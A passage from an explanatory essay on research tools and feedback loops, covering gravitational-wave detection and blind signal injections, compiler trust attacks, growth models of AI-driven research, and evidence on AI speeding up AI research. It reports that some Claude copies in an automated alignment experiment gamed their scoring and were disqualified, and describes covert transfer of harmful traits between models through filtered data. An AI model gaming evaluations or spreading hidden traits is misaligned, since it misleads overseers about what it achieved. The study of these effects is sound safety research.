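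The philosopher Allan Franklin replied, in works including *How to Avoid the Experimenters' Regress* (1999), that physicists can break the circle by calibration. They sent electrical pulses of known strength into a bar and checked whether the detector registered them. Perovic (2017), in *Experimenter's regress argument, empiricism, and the calibration of the Large Hadron Collider*, summarises Franklin's view that calibration validates results independently of how anyone interprets them. Collins answered that the test assumes a gravitational wave affects the bar much as an electrical pulse does. In notes on a Cardiff University website, he argues that Weber could have defended his case for longer by refusing this form of calibration.

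Collins is right that the assumption could have been false, but it was much less doubtful than Weber's claim. Weber had also made a mistake that could be exposed without any theory of gravity. He reported that his detector and another group's had responded at the same moments, but the two laboratories turned out to have recorded their times in different time zones, so the data he had matched were more than four hours apart. His method had found coincidences where there couldn't be any, so it would find them in any data.

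Collins (2011) recalls that by about 1975 only Weber believed he had seen gravitational waves. *Conflicting Expert Testimony and the Search for Gravitational Waves* (2022) takes a position between Collins and Franklin, arguing that the experiments alone may not have forced a conclusion, but that physicists also had good reasons to find some colleagues more credible than others. Stronger evidence came later from laser interferometers, which work on a different principle from Weber's bars. According to *Terrestrial Laser Interferometers* (2021), they became far more sensitive than any bar and still found no events of the size Weber had claimed.

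### A false signal in LIGO's data

Before LIGO, a pair of American interferometers, made the first confirmed detection of gravitational waves in 2015, its scientists had rehearsed for one. They and the scientists of Virgo, a similar detector in Italy, agreed that a few colleagues could secretly add false signals to the data by moving the detectors' mirrors. A record of what they had added, if anything, would stay in a sealed envelope until the analysis was complete.

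On 16 September 2010 the detectors recorded what looked like two very dense objects spiralling together. According to LIGO's account, the teams alerted telescopes, searched for instrumental faults and estimated that noise would produce such a coincidence about once in 7,000 years. To estimate such rates, analysts shift one detector's data in time relative to another's, so that no real wave can line up, and count the coincidences that remain. Weber's time-zone mistake had shifted data in the same way by accident. The scientists wrote a paper announcing the discovery and voted unanimously that the evidence was sufficient. In March 2011 they opened the envelope and learned that the signal was false.

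Nautilus published an account by scientists who had worked on the signal for six months without knowing whether it was real. They had to be kept uncertain because people may behave differently when they know they are being tested. The exercise therefore tested their judgement and procedures as well as their software.

The envelope also showed that the analysts had mistaken a black hole and a neutron star for two black holes, and had located the signal in the wrong part of the sky. Within hours they traced both discrepancies to the old software used to plant the signal, which had an outdated model of the signal and a wrong sign for one detector. Another search method, which looks for any short burst without assuming its shape, did not count the signal as a detection. Slides from ICRR (2011), a Japanese research institute, show that the method's estimated rate for noise of that strength was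 once every 3.3 years, too frequent for its threshold of once in 8 years. If the signal had been real, nobody could have been sure which method was right.

Planted signals can cause confusion if people lose track of them. *GW070605* (Fong, Cannon and colleagues, 2026) describes a search of LIGO's old data with modern software, which found what looked like two neutron stars merging in June 2007. The software estimated that noise would produce a candidate that strong less than once in a billion years. The signal indeed wasn't noise, but the control channel for one of the mirrors showed that someone had planted it. No list of planted signals included it. The older software ignored any signal that didn't appear in at least two detectors, and only one had been running at the time.

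The 2010 signal also helped Fong and colleagues measure how much the search software had improved. The older program's sensitivity was on record only at the point where signals disappear into noise, and there the old and new programs performed about equally. The 2010 signal gave them another point of comparison because they knew the distance to its imaginary source and the confidence level at which the old program had detected it. At that level, they estimate that the new software detects about 55 times as many signals. The estimate depends on a single event, but they could not have calculated it without the planted signal.

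### Flaws that pass from one generation to the next

Unlike LIGO's interferometers, some tools build their own successors, and they may pass on faults that nobody can find by inspecting the new version. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, warned about this in a 1984 lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. Programmers normally use the existing version of a compiler to translate the next version's source code, the text they write and read, into machine code. Thompson showed that a compromised compiler can add a flaw during translation that appears nowhere in the source code, so reviewing that code more carefully doesn't help. The new compiler then adds the flaw to the version after it.

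The computer scientist David A. Wheeler published a remedy in 2005, building on an earlier suggestion by Henry Spencer. It tests a suspect compiler, A, using a second compiler, T, from an independent source. The tester uses T to translate A's source code, which gives a new compiler, X. The machine code of X will differ from that of A, because T arranges instructions differently, but X should behave as the source code describes. The tester then uses X to translate the same source code again. If A also behaves as its source code describes, the result should match A bit for bit. If A carries a hidden flaw that T lacks, the two will differ.

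T can be slow and even faulty, as long as it translates this one program correctly and doesn't carry the same hidden flaw. The comparison can also fail for innocent reasons. In Wheeler's first trial, on a small C compiler, the two versions did not match until he had tracked down some ordinary bugs. A match shows only that the machine code corresponds to the source code, so a flaw written openly into the source would pass.

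Language models can inherit traits from other models in a way that is also hard to see. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a plain list and trained a second copy of the original model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the second model chose owls more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before. They repeated the experiment with a first model that they had trained into harmful behaviour, and filtered out numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. The model trained on the remaining numbers gave harmful answers to nearly 10% of a set of harmless questions, while models trained on numbers from ordinary models almost never did.

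The effect depends on teacher and student starting from the same or a very similar model. The mathematics shows why. Let the two share the same starting weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour, and let Δ be the small change that gave the teacher its trait. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the starting model's by about JΔ, where the matrix J records how much each output changes with each weight. If the student takes one small step of size η to reduce the squared difference between its output and the teacher's, its weights change by ηJᵀJΔ. The overlap between that step and the teacher's own change is

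Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η|JΔ|²,

which is never negative. The student moves toward the teacher, or at least not away from it, whatever the input is about. If the two start from different weights, they have different matrices and the argument fails. It also covers only a single small step, so it doesn't predict how strong the trait will become.

Later evidence on how robust the effect is has been mixed. Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, traced it mostly to the few places in the data where teachers with different preferences would have written different things. Rewording the prompts usually suppressed it. But *Phantom Transfer* (2026) reported a modified version, using ordinary text instead of numbers, that worked between different models and persisted even when the data was completely paraphrased. Using a different model to produce or rewrite training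 data therefore offers some protection but no guarantee.

Wheeler's exact comparison has no direct equivalent for trained models. It relies on the fact that two translations of the same source code should be identical if neither has been tampered with. Training runs that begin from different models produce different results even without tampering, so a mismatch would not reveal it. Researchers have to compare the models' behaviour instead, and they can do that only on the questions they think to ask.

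### When agreement counts as evidence

Agreement between two instruments strongly supports a result only if they would probably have disagreed had the result been wrong. Suppose they agree 90% of the time when a result is right. If they work in unrelated ways, they might agree on the same wrong answer 5% of the time, and their agreement multiplies the odds that the result is right by 0.9/0.05, or 18. If a shared fault makes them agree on the wrong answer 80% of the time, their agreement multiplies the odds by only about 1.1.

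By this standard, the photograph of the diatom added almost nothing to what the eye had seen through the same lenses, whereas Woodward's count could easily have contradicted him, and did. Regnault varied the glass and the pressure so that his thermometers had a real chance to disagree. Whether two tools are independent depends more on how people made them than on how different they look. Two compilers with different names may both derive from the same earlier one, and the same is true of language models.

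Planted answers let researchers measure how often a check misses something, which they can't learn from agreement alone. But a single success is weak evidence. A team that finds the only planted signal could still have a true detection rate as low as 5%, because a team with that rate would succeed one time in twenty. With the same 95% confidence, ten successes out of ten put the rate above 74%, and it takes 59 out of 59 to put it above 95%. LIGO's analysts measured their software's detection rate separately, using large numbers of simulated signals.

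These figures apply to real signals only if the planted ones are equally hard to find. Nobert's lines were a good test of how well a lens separates fine lines, but a poor guide to whether a diatom has pits or bumps. LIGO could imitate a merger well because general relativity predicts the shape of the signal. Researchers who plant a hidden aim in an AI model to see whether their colleagues can find it have no comparable theory of what a naturally occurring hidden aim would look like.

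## Do the gains from better tools outrun the growing difficulty of research?

The history of a single instrument can't show whether its feedback loop was typical. Several researchers have looked for patterns across hundreds of discoveries, and economists have measured how much research it takes to keep a technology improving. The discoveries suggest that better tools led to almost every advance in science, but the economists find that each further advance takes more research than the last.

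### Counting discoveries

In *Redefining the scientific method*, Krauss (2024) examined 761 major discoveries, consisting of all 533 that won a Nobel Prize in science between 1901 and 2022 and 228 others from seven textbooks that list the hundred greatest scientists or discoveries. Only 71% involved all three parts of the textbook scientific method (observation, experiment and hypothesis testing). But Krauss concludes that every one required a sophisticated method or instrument.

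This claim is hard to refute because Krauss counts mathematics and statistics as methods. Roger Penrose's 1965 proof about black holes involved no observation or experiment, but it still fits the claim because it used advanced mathematics. A counterexample would have to be a major discovery made without an instrument, statistics or advanced mathematics, and modern science offers few candidates. *Predictable serendipity* (2026), also by Krauss, makes a more testable claim. Scientists reported a lucky moment in about one in six major discoveries, and Krauss argues that these discoveries came soon after the tool that made them possible. For example, a new spectrograph revealed the first planet outside the solar system. The claim would be wrong if many such discoveries had come decades after the tool.

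The sample also contains only successes. If scientists invented 1,000 new tools and 50 led to major discoveries, every discovery in the sample would have depended on a tool, even though 95% of the tools led to none. Ordinary research that discovers little also uses instruments and statistics, so their presence doesn't explain why some projects succeed. The same bias affects Krauss's *Debunking revolutionary paradigm shifts*, which reports that scientists have abandoned only 1% of these discoveries and none of the major methods, because prize committees and textbook authors choose results that have lasted.

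Krauss (2026), in *Discovery tools*, comes closer to the question of feedback by studying the origins of the ten tools that contributed to the most Nobel-winning discoveries, including the electron microscope, the particle accelerator and X-ray diffraction. Their inventors had generally run into the limits of an earlier tool. Theodor Svedberg, for instance, built the ultracentrifuge, which separates tiny particles by spinning them very fast, because microscopes of the day could not measure these particles well enough.

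A tool's limits may give someone a reason to replace it, even if the old tool doesn't help to build the new one. The electron microscope went beyond the limit of light microscopes, but it came from work on focusing electron beams with magnetic coils. An existing tool contributed more directly to electrophoresis, which separates molecules with an electric field. Arne Tiselius developed it using the ultracentrifuge that his doctoral supervisor, Svedberg, had recently built. But the ultracentrifuge helped to produce a different tool, not a better ultracentrifuge.

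In a 1976 paper, Eric von Hippel of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology traced 111 innovations in four kinds of instrument: gas chromatographs, nuclear magnetic resonance spectrometers, ultraviolet spectrophotometers and transmission electron microscopes. Users had invented, built and first tested all four original instruments, 82% of the major improvements, and 70% of the minor improvements whose origin von Hippel could establish. Manufacturers then made the users' prototypes more reliable and easier to operate. Von Hippel later found that users had also developed most of the major innovations in semiconductor processing, according to BBVA OpenMind's *innovation by users*.

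This is the best evidence that new tools commonly come from users finding and fixing the faults of existing ones. But von Hippel studied only innovations that reached the market, so users may also have produced most of the ones that failed. The percentages show who made the improvements, but not whether a worse instrument would have delayed them.

Scientists have been putting more of their effort into methods. Krauss, Rosenfeld and Bornmann (2026), in *The rise of methods-driven science*, found that papers about methods rose from 20% of all papers in the natural sciences in 1980 to 40% in 2019. Scientists may be doing this because better methods now bring larger rewards, or because improving a method takes more work than it used to, and a count of papers can't distinguish between these explanations.

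### More research for each doubling

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured how much research it takes to sustain progress. In their best-known example, Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but keeping up that pace took 18 times as many researchers by the end. They estimated the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers. They found similar declines in research productivity in farming and medicine. For the US economy as a whole, they estimated that the growth produced by a given amount of research halves about every 13 years.

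The result depends on measuring progress in percentages. Over those 43 years the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21.5 times, a three-million-fold increase. Measured by the number of transistors each researcher added to a chip per year, productivity therefore rose roughly 165,000-fold. Each doubling was harder to achieve than the last, but it also added twice as many transistors.

Economists use a simple growth model to keep these two effects apart:

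dA/dt = A^φ · R^λ

Here *A* is the level of the technology, such as the number of transistors on a chip, and *t* is time, so dA/dt is the speed at which the technology improves. *R* is the amount of research effort at time *t*. The exponent φ (phi) describes how the level of the technology affects further progress. Better technology makes the next improvement of a given size easier if φ is above zero and harder if φ is below zero. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much it helps to have more people working at once. Doubling the effort doubles the speed if λ = 1, but multiplies it by only about 1.4 if λ = 0.5, because people duplicate some of one another's work.

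Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate as a proportion of the present level:

(dA/dt)/A = A^(φ − 1) · R^λ

When φ is below 1, the growth rate falls as *A* rises, unless research effort rises too. To keep the growth rate constant, each doubling of the technology requires (1 − φ)/λ doublings of effort. Turned upside down, this is the returns to research, the number of times the technology doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort:

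r = λ/(1 − φ)

For chips, 21.5 doublings of the technology took about 4.2 doublings of effort (an 18-fold increase), so the returns were roughly 5. If λ is 1, φ is about 0.8. Better chips therefore made further improvements easier, but not by enough to sustain percentage growth without more researchers. Returns are much lower for the whole economy. In a recent paper discussed below, Jones and Christopher Tonetti take λ = 1 and φ = −2 from the 2020 study, which gives returns of one third.

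### When the technology does the research

In Moore's law, people supplied the research effort and companies paid for it. Returns of 5 did not make progress explode, because a chip with twice as many transistors didn't do twice as much research. Suppose instead that the technology itself supplies the effort, so that *R* is proportional to *A*. The growth rate is then proportional to

A^(λ + φ − 1).

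If λ + φ is above 1, the exponent is positive, and growth speeds up as the technology improves. If the sum is below 1, growth slows, and if it is exactly 1, growth stays constant. For φ below 1, λ + φ > 1 is the same as λ > 1 − φ, or r > 1. When r > 1, the gains from a better technology outrun the growing difficulty of improving it.

The following table shows one case on each side of the line. The two cases differ only in φ. In both, λ is 0.5 and the first doubling takes a year.

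| | φ = 0.75 | φ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| λ + φ | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| Returns to research, λ/(1 − φ) | 2 | 0.67 |
| Time for each doubling, compared with the one before | 0.84 | 1.19 |
| Time for the tenth doubling | 2.5 months | 4.8 years |
| Total time for ten doublings | 5.2 years | 24.6 years |

With φ = 0.75, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into 6.3 years. No real technology can do that, so something the formula leaves out, such as a physical limit or a shortage of another input, must end the acceleration. With φ = 0.25, the technology keeps improving, but more and more slowly. The threshold of 1 therefore differs a little from a loop gain of 1, because the total improvement is finite when the loop gain is below 1.

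Lathes, microscopes and sequencers never came close to meeting the model's assumption, because doubling a microscope's resolution doesn't double the number of people designing microscopes. AI software might meet it. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) treats the amount of AI labour as computing power multiplied by software efficiency. If programmers halve the computing power a model needs, a company can run twice as many copies on the same chips. *R* is then proportional to *A*, as long as AI does all the research and computing power stays fixed.

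The paper notes that this models an efficiency explosion rather than an intelligence explosion, because the copies become more numerous but no smarter. It suggests that the result is something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent. That is reasonable if AI can do all of the research and the copies need only computing power to run. If either assumption fails, the model could also be too optimistic.

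### Estimates for AI software

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) urged people on all sides to write down how much improvement they expected from a given investment in intelligence, so that historical evidence could prove some of them wrong. Estimating returns to research is one way to do this.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a 2024 study by Ege Erdil and colleagues as the most detailed work on returns to software research. Erdil's group, at the research organisation Epoch AI, has estimated returns of about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and about 1.4 for image-recognition software. These estimates fall on opposite sides of the threshold, and their margins of error are wide. The 2025 paper concludes that returns may be high enough for software progress to accelerate by itself, and that developers should prepare for this possibility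 even though the evidence is inconclusive.

The estimates are uncertain because companies rarely publish how many people work on a piece of software, and because progress in a chess program may be a poor guide to progress in language models. The estimates also come mostly from years when people did nearly all the research.

Another problem could make the estimates too high. The computing power used for experiments grew along with the number of researchers, so an estimate based only on the number of researchers also includes the effect of the added computing power. Suppose the true returns are 1.4 when both grow together, and each contributes half. If AI then multiplies the number of researchers while computing power stays the same, the returns are only 0.7, and progress slows down instead of speeding up.

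### Does computing power limit the loop?

AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so the answer depends partly on whether more thinking can replace experiments. Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), to measure how easily one input can replace another. At σ = 0, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like drivers and taxis. When σ is above 1, a company can make up for a shortage of one input by using enough of the other.

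*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates σ for AI research in two ways and gets opposite answers. In its main model, labour and computing power are strong substitutes, so a growing number of AI researchers could keep speeding up progress with the same chips. The alternative model accounts for experiments on the largest AI models needing more computing power every year. In that model, σ is close to zero, so extra researchers achieve little without more chips. According to the paper, its data on computing power and wages are limited, and its researchers plan randomised trials to measure σ better.

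A short calculation shows how much depends on this number. Suppose that labour becomes unlimited while computing power stays fixed. If *s* is labour's share of the cost of research beforehand and σ is below 1, total research output can rise by at most a factor of

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

If labour accounts for half the cost, output can rise to at most 1.3 times its original level at σ = 0.3, 2 times at σ = 0.5 and 16 times at σ = 0.8. There is no gain at σ = 0 and no limit at σ = 1 or above. The σ = 0.5 case is the same as Amdahl's law. So if σ is below 1, a fixed stock of chips eventually stops the acceleration, but at 0.8 output could grow a lot first.

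More efficient software could postpone the limit by also reducing the compute that experiments need. If ideas that work on small models usually work on large ones, researchers can run many small experiments. But if they have to test ideas on the largest models, and those models keep growing, the saved compute will go into bigger experiments rather than more of them.

Waiting for new chips also slows a loop down, even if its gain stays the same. Yudkowsky gives the example of the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 more, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It was that slow only because 0.6% of the neutrons came out after a delay. If all of them had come out at once, with the same average, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky's scenario for a sudden intelligence explosion likewise has an AI improving its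 software without waiting for new chip factories. The reactor shows why a loop that runs through factories could be much slower than one that runs only through software, though he did not offer it as evidence about AI.

### The slowest tasks

Computing power is only one possible bottleneck in research. According to *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), economists forecast much smaller effects from AI than AI researchers do, largely because economists expect "weak links" (bottlenecks) to limit the gains. Jones (2026) writes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that computers can invert matrices extremely fast, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. AI systems now make some of these choices too, so what was a weak link for earlier computers may not be one for AI.

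Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, looked for the past effect of weak links. They estimate that machines did about a third of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. A company hands a task to a machine when the machine becomes as cheap as a worker, so the switch saves almost nothing. The gain comes afterwards because machines improve faster than people do, by an estimated 3.6 percentage points a year or more. At that rate, a machine does about twice as much twenty years after the switch as it would have if it had improved only at the worker's pace.

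They then asked what would have happened if machines had kept improving since 1950 but had taken over no new tasks. In their calculation, at least 87% of productivity growth disappears. Faster machines would have helped little because people would still have done the other two thirds of the work at nearly the same speed as before. For research tools, this suggests that taking on new tasks matters more in the long run than getting faster at old ones.

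The figure of 87% is less certain than it looks. The paper is a draft with a note that its numbers may change, and Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk Jones and Tonetti gave a few weeks earlier, attributes only "around half" of past growth to automation. Their estimate also depends on σ, here the elasticity between tasks, which they set at 0.3. At 0.1, the share falls to 57%. They asked ChatGPT which tasks machines were doing in each decade, a step they call "heroic". If automation went half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the lower bound on the machines' advantage drops from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

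They have simpler evidence that weak links exist. A modern chip has 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s, yet the share of American private business income that goes to computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. That share should have risen if computers could easily replace everything else. Computing became so plentiful that other things limited what businesses could do with it.

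Weak links are so restrictive that even perfectly automating a large part of the economy would have a modest effect. Jones and Tonetti calculate this effect using the formula above for unlimited labour. Software makes up only about 2% of the economy, so if AI did all the work that software does now, infinitely well, total output would rise by about 1%. If AI did half of all the work that people are paid for, which is a third of the economy, output would rise by less than a fifth. Research at an AI company may have fewer weak links than a whole economy, because most of the work happens on computers, but the calculation shows why the tasks left unautomated matter.

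AI systems can remove some of the weak links that limit them. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes two ways AI can improve. A more efficient model does more of the same work with each chip, while a more capable one takes over tasks that only people could do before. In the paper's model, a 1% improvement in the technology shrinks the share of tasks that need people by μ%. If μ is 0.5, a fourfold improvement halves that share. By Amdahl's law, this doubles the maximum speed-up, which efficiency gains alone could not do. Nobody yet knows the value of μ for AI research, and the last tasks may be the hardest to automate.

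Jones and Tonetti simulated a future in which automation produces ideas and ideas lead to more automation. They based one version on the private business sector and another on the computer industry, and assumed returns to research of one third in both. If machines eventually take over every task, growth explodes in both versions. If the share of tasks left to people shrinks toward zero but never reaches it, growth explodes only in the computer version, where each doubling of the stock of ideas leads to about ten doublings of machine productivity, compared with about four in the business version. Growth can therefore explode even when returns to research are low, if each idea improves the machines enough, unless some fixed share of tasks always needs a person.

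In the business version, economic growth rises only from 2% to 2.5% a year by 2075. In the computer version, income becomes infinite around 2060, so the model stops being realistic some time before then. Even in that version, the explosion takes about 40 years, because people must do the remaining tasks until machines can take them over. If 3% of tasks always need a person, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people improve, which Jones and Tonetti assume to be 0.5% a year. In the business version, growth in this case looks the same as it would under full automation for the next 75 years, so during that time nobody could tell from the growth rate alone whether some tasks would always need people.

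## How much have AI systems sped up AI research and alignment research so far?

Growth models require a figure for how much AI helps with research, and several groups began to measure it in 2026. There is now an estimate of the effect on AI research in general at a whole company, but for alignment research there are only experiments on particular tasks.

### Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled

Staff from METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems, spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic between August and October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would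 not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3.

The published case for a speedup depends mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a news summary of METR's assessment, the scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4, possibly because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration. The estimate also relies on models that outsiders can't use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models' scores alone could be read as a single jump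 followed by progress at the old rate.

Faster progress on an index doesn't show that AI help caused the speedup. Epoch AI found that the best score on its public index began rising about 90% faster in April 2024, when AI systems still did little of the research. The speedup roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering.

METR, which had internal data on the causes, was confident that the recent acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute, and guessed that AI help accounted for about 80% of it. If the pace has doubled and AI help supplied 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2 times the old one, so AI help would be making progress about 1.7 times (2/1.2) as fast as it would otherwise be.

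Outsiders can't check the 80%, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. So there is some public support for the doubling, but the claim about what caused it rests largely on METR's judgement.

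The public alternatives are weaker evidence. Anthropic's staff estimated that the Mythos Preview model made them about four times as productive, and the company reported that it increased the amount of code they merged eightfold. METR (2026) warned in July that self-reports need to be interpreted with great caution and that research progress is hard to infer from lines of code. In May, METR (2026) had criticised another Anthropic staff survey for its sample size and the framing of its questions.

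Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for when AI has dramatically accelerated progress, which the company sets at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

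### Ten times the labour for twice the progress

Researchers themselves must have sped up by much more than a factor of two, as Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. Models improve partly because companies train them with more computing power and partly because researchers find better methods. Let *c* and *s* be the rates of progress from these two sources. If *c* stays the same while the total doubles, progress from better methods must rise to

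2(c + s) − c = 2s + c,

which is 2 + c/s times its old rate. If computing power used to contribute between half as much as better methods and the same amount, researchers must now be finding improvements 2.5 to 3 times as fast. This matches Cotra's own figure, which she widens to between 2 and 3 because METR's estimates are uncertain.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, the rate of discovery grows only as the square root of labour, so a two- to threefold increase in that rate implies a four- to ninefold increase in labour. Cotra raises this to about tenfold because faster research uses up the easy improvements sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold. The two estimates are encouragingly close, but Cotra's comes from a simple model and the staff's is the kind of self-report that METR distrusts.

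The doubling is also evidence about whether computing power limits research, on which the estimates in the previous section disagreed. As calculated there, if labour accounts for half the cost of research, even unlimited labour could double output only if σ is at least 0.5. If AI labour did double the pace, the estimate that put σ close to zero is probably wrong for present-day research. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, likewise thinks the result rules out the strongest claims about bottlenecks, but not a shortage of computing power later on. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

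These figures compare research with AI help to research without it, so they don't measure the loop gain, which depends on how much a slightly better model adds. Davidson divides the loop into three stages: better models provide more research labour, more labour produces more total research effort, and more effort produces better models. The assessment convinced him that the first stage is much stronger than he had thought, but it changed his view of the second only a little. People also remain part of the loop. Bot Mutiny reports METR's finding that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training.

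### OpenAI's loss record

Developers first train a language model to predict a huge amount of text, a stage called pretraining. The loss measures how badly the model then predicts text it has not seen. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) argues that developers should publish this figure so that they can compare models and agree on safety standards. OpenAI released its own figures for 13 models, all tested on the same sample of the company's code.

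The figure, called log-perplexity, is the average of −log *p* over all the pieces of a text, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the piece that actually came next. A perfect predictor would score 0. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and a model that scored about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the right continuation rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the third model.

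In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to pretraining loss over time. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. The factor of seven is uncertain because the second line covers only nine months and the first smooths over very uneven progress. The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone lowered the loss by about 0.08, as much as the first line falls in three and a half years.

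The record also doesn't identify causes. OpenAI may have used more computing power, better data or better methods, and AI may have helped with any of them. Pachocki wrote that AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, but that forecast doesn't show how much AI contributed in 2026.

Loss is only a proxy for what a model can do, because developers train models further after pretraining. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, found that among open-weight models with the same pretraining loss, scores on the Epoch index still rose about half as fast as the best scores among all open-weight models. The same may not be true of OpenAI's models, but a sevenfold faster fall in loss need not mean sevenfold faster progress.

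### Choosing experiments

METR compared two periods, and many things changed between them. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) comes closer to measuring what a better model adds, because it gave 20 models the same research problems. It tests one skill, deciding which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. The model chooses each experiment, and the same coding agent carries out the experiments for every model. The eight problems are open-ended and typical of AI research. Sherburn recruited 24 human experts and used the best expert attempt at each problem as the standard.

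A model that reaches the expert's score with half the computing power for experiments gets a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Its average run cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's. The best models' multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since then.

Sherburn found no sudden change in the quality of the final results, however, and performance on that measure kept doubling every 14.6 months. The two measures can differ because results tend to level off as computing power increases. Suppose an expert has to double the computing power to get from 80 points to 82. A model that gets 82 points with the original amount of computing power has a multiplier of 2, though its result is barely better. The faster trend matters most where computing power for experiments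 is scarce, as it is at AI companies. The trend doesn't show that models have begun to reach conclusions that experts could not.

AI systems also improve the hardware they run on, but that feedback takes longer. AI shrank units on OpenAI's Jalapeño chip by 8% and 10%. If those units filled half the chip, its total area would shrink by 4% to 5%, and no model could benefit until a factory had made the chip. Software fixes help much sooner. When Claude found the setting that was crashing Anthropic's training jobs, the jobs could resume almost at once.

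### Nine copies of Claude

No estimate like METR's exists for alignment research. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safe, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped this part of the investigation midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. Nobody outside the company can therefore tell whether its alignment research has sped up as much as its other research. The public evidence on this comes from experiments.

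The experiment in Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), published in April, concerned weak-to-strong supervision. People may one day have to train models that are more capable than they are. To imitate this, researchers have a weak model teach a strong one and see whether the strong model does better than its teacher. The score is the share of the performance gap that the strong model recovers:

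PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher),

where the ceiling is the best that the strong model could do with correct answers to learn from. If the teacher gets 60% of questions right, the ceiling is 80% and the student gets 75%, the score is 15/20, or 0.75.

Two Anthropic researchers spent seven days refining four promising methods from earlier work and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days and reached 0.97. Each copy had its own workspace, a shared forum for exchanging results with the others, and access to a server that scored its ideas. Their work totaled 800 hours and cost about $18,000.

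Two people working eight hours a day for a week put in 112 hours, so the copies of Claude had about seven times as many hours. They used the time well only because the researchers had given each one a different, if vague, direction to explore. Without this, the copies all settled on similar ideas and reached not quite three times the human score. They also did worse when they had to follow a fixed sequence of steps.

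Some copies tried to game the score. On mathematics problems, one found that the most common answer was usually right and had the strong model choose it, which bypassed the teacher. Another was supposed to train the strong model to judge whether code was correct, but ran the code and read off the answers instead. The researchers caught and disqualified these entries, which would have raised the score without revealing anything about how to supervise a stronger model.

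The best method, which Claude had developed on chat data, carried over partly to new tasks, scoring 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made coding worse. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production systems, it found no statistically significant improvement.

The result on Sonnet 4 matters most for a feedback loop. Anthropic chose this problem partly because better weak-to-strong methods could help train AI systems to judge research that has no clear score. Those systems could then do more of alignment research, including the search for better weak-to-strong methods. This loop requires methods that work on the models doing the research, and the one method tested on Sonnet 4 did not. Anthropic tried only one idea and scored it in a simple way, so other ideas may still work. The result shows that a method's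 score of 0.97 on two small models is a poor guide to whether it will help a large one.

### Ten known faults

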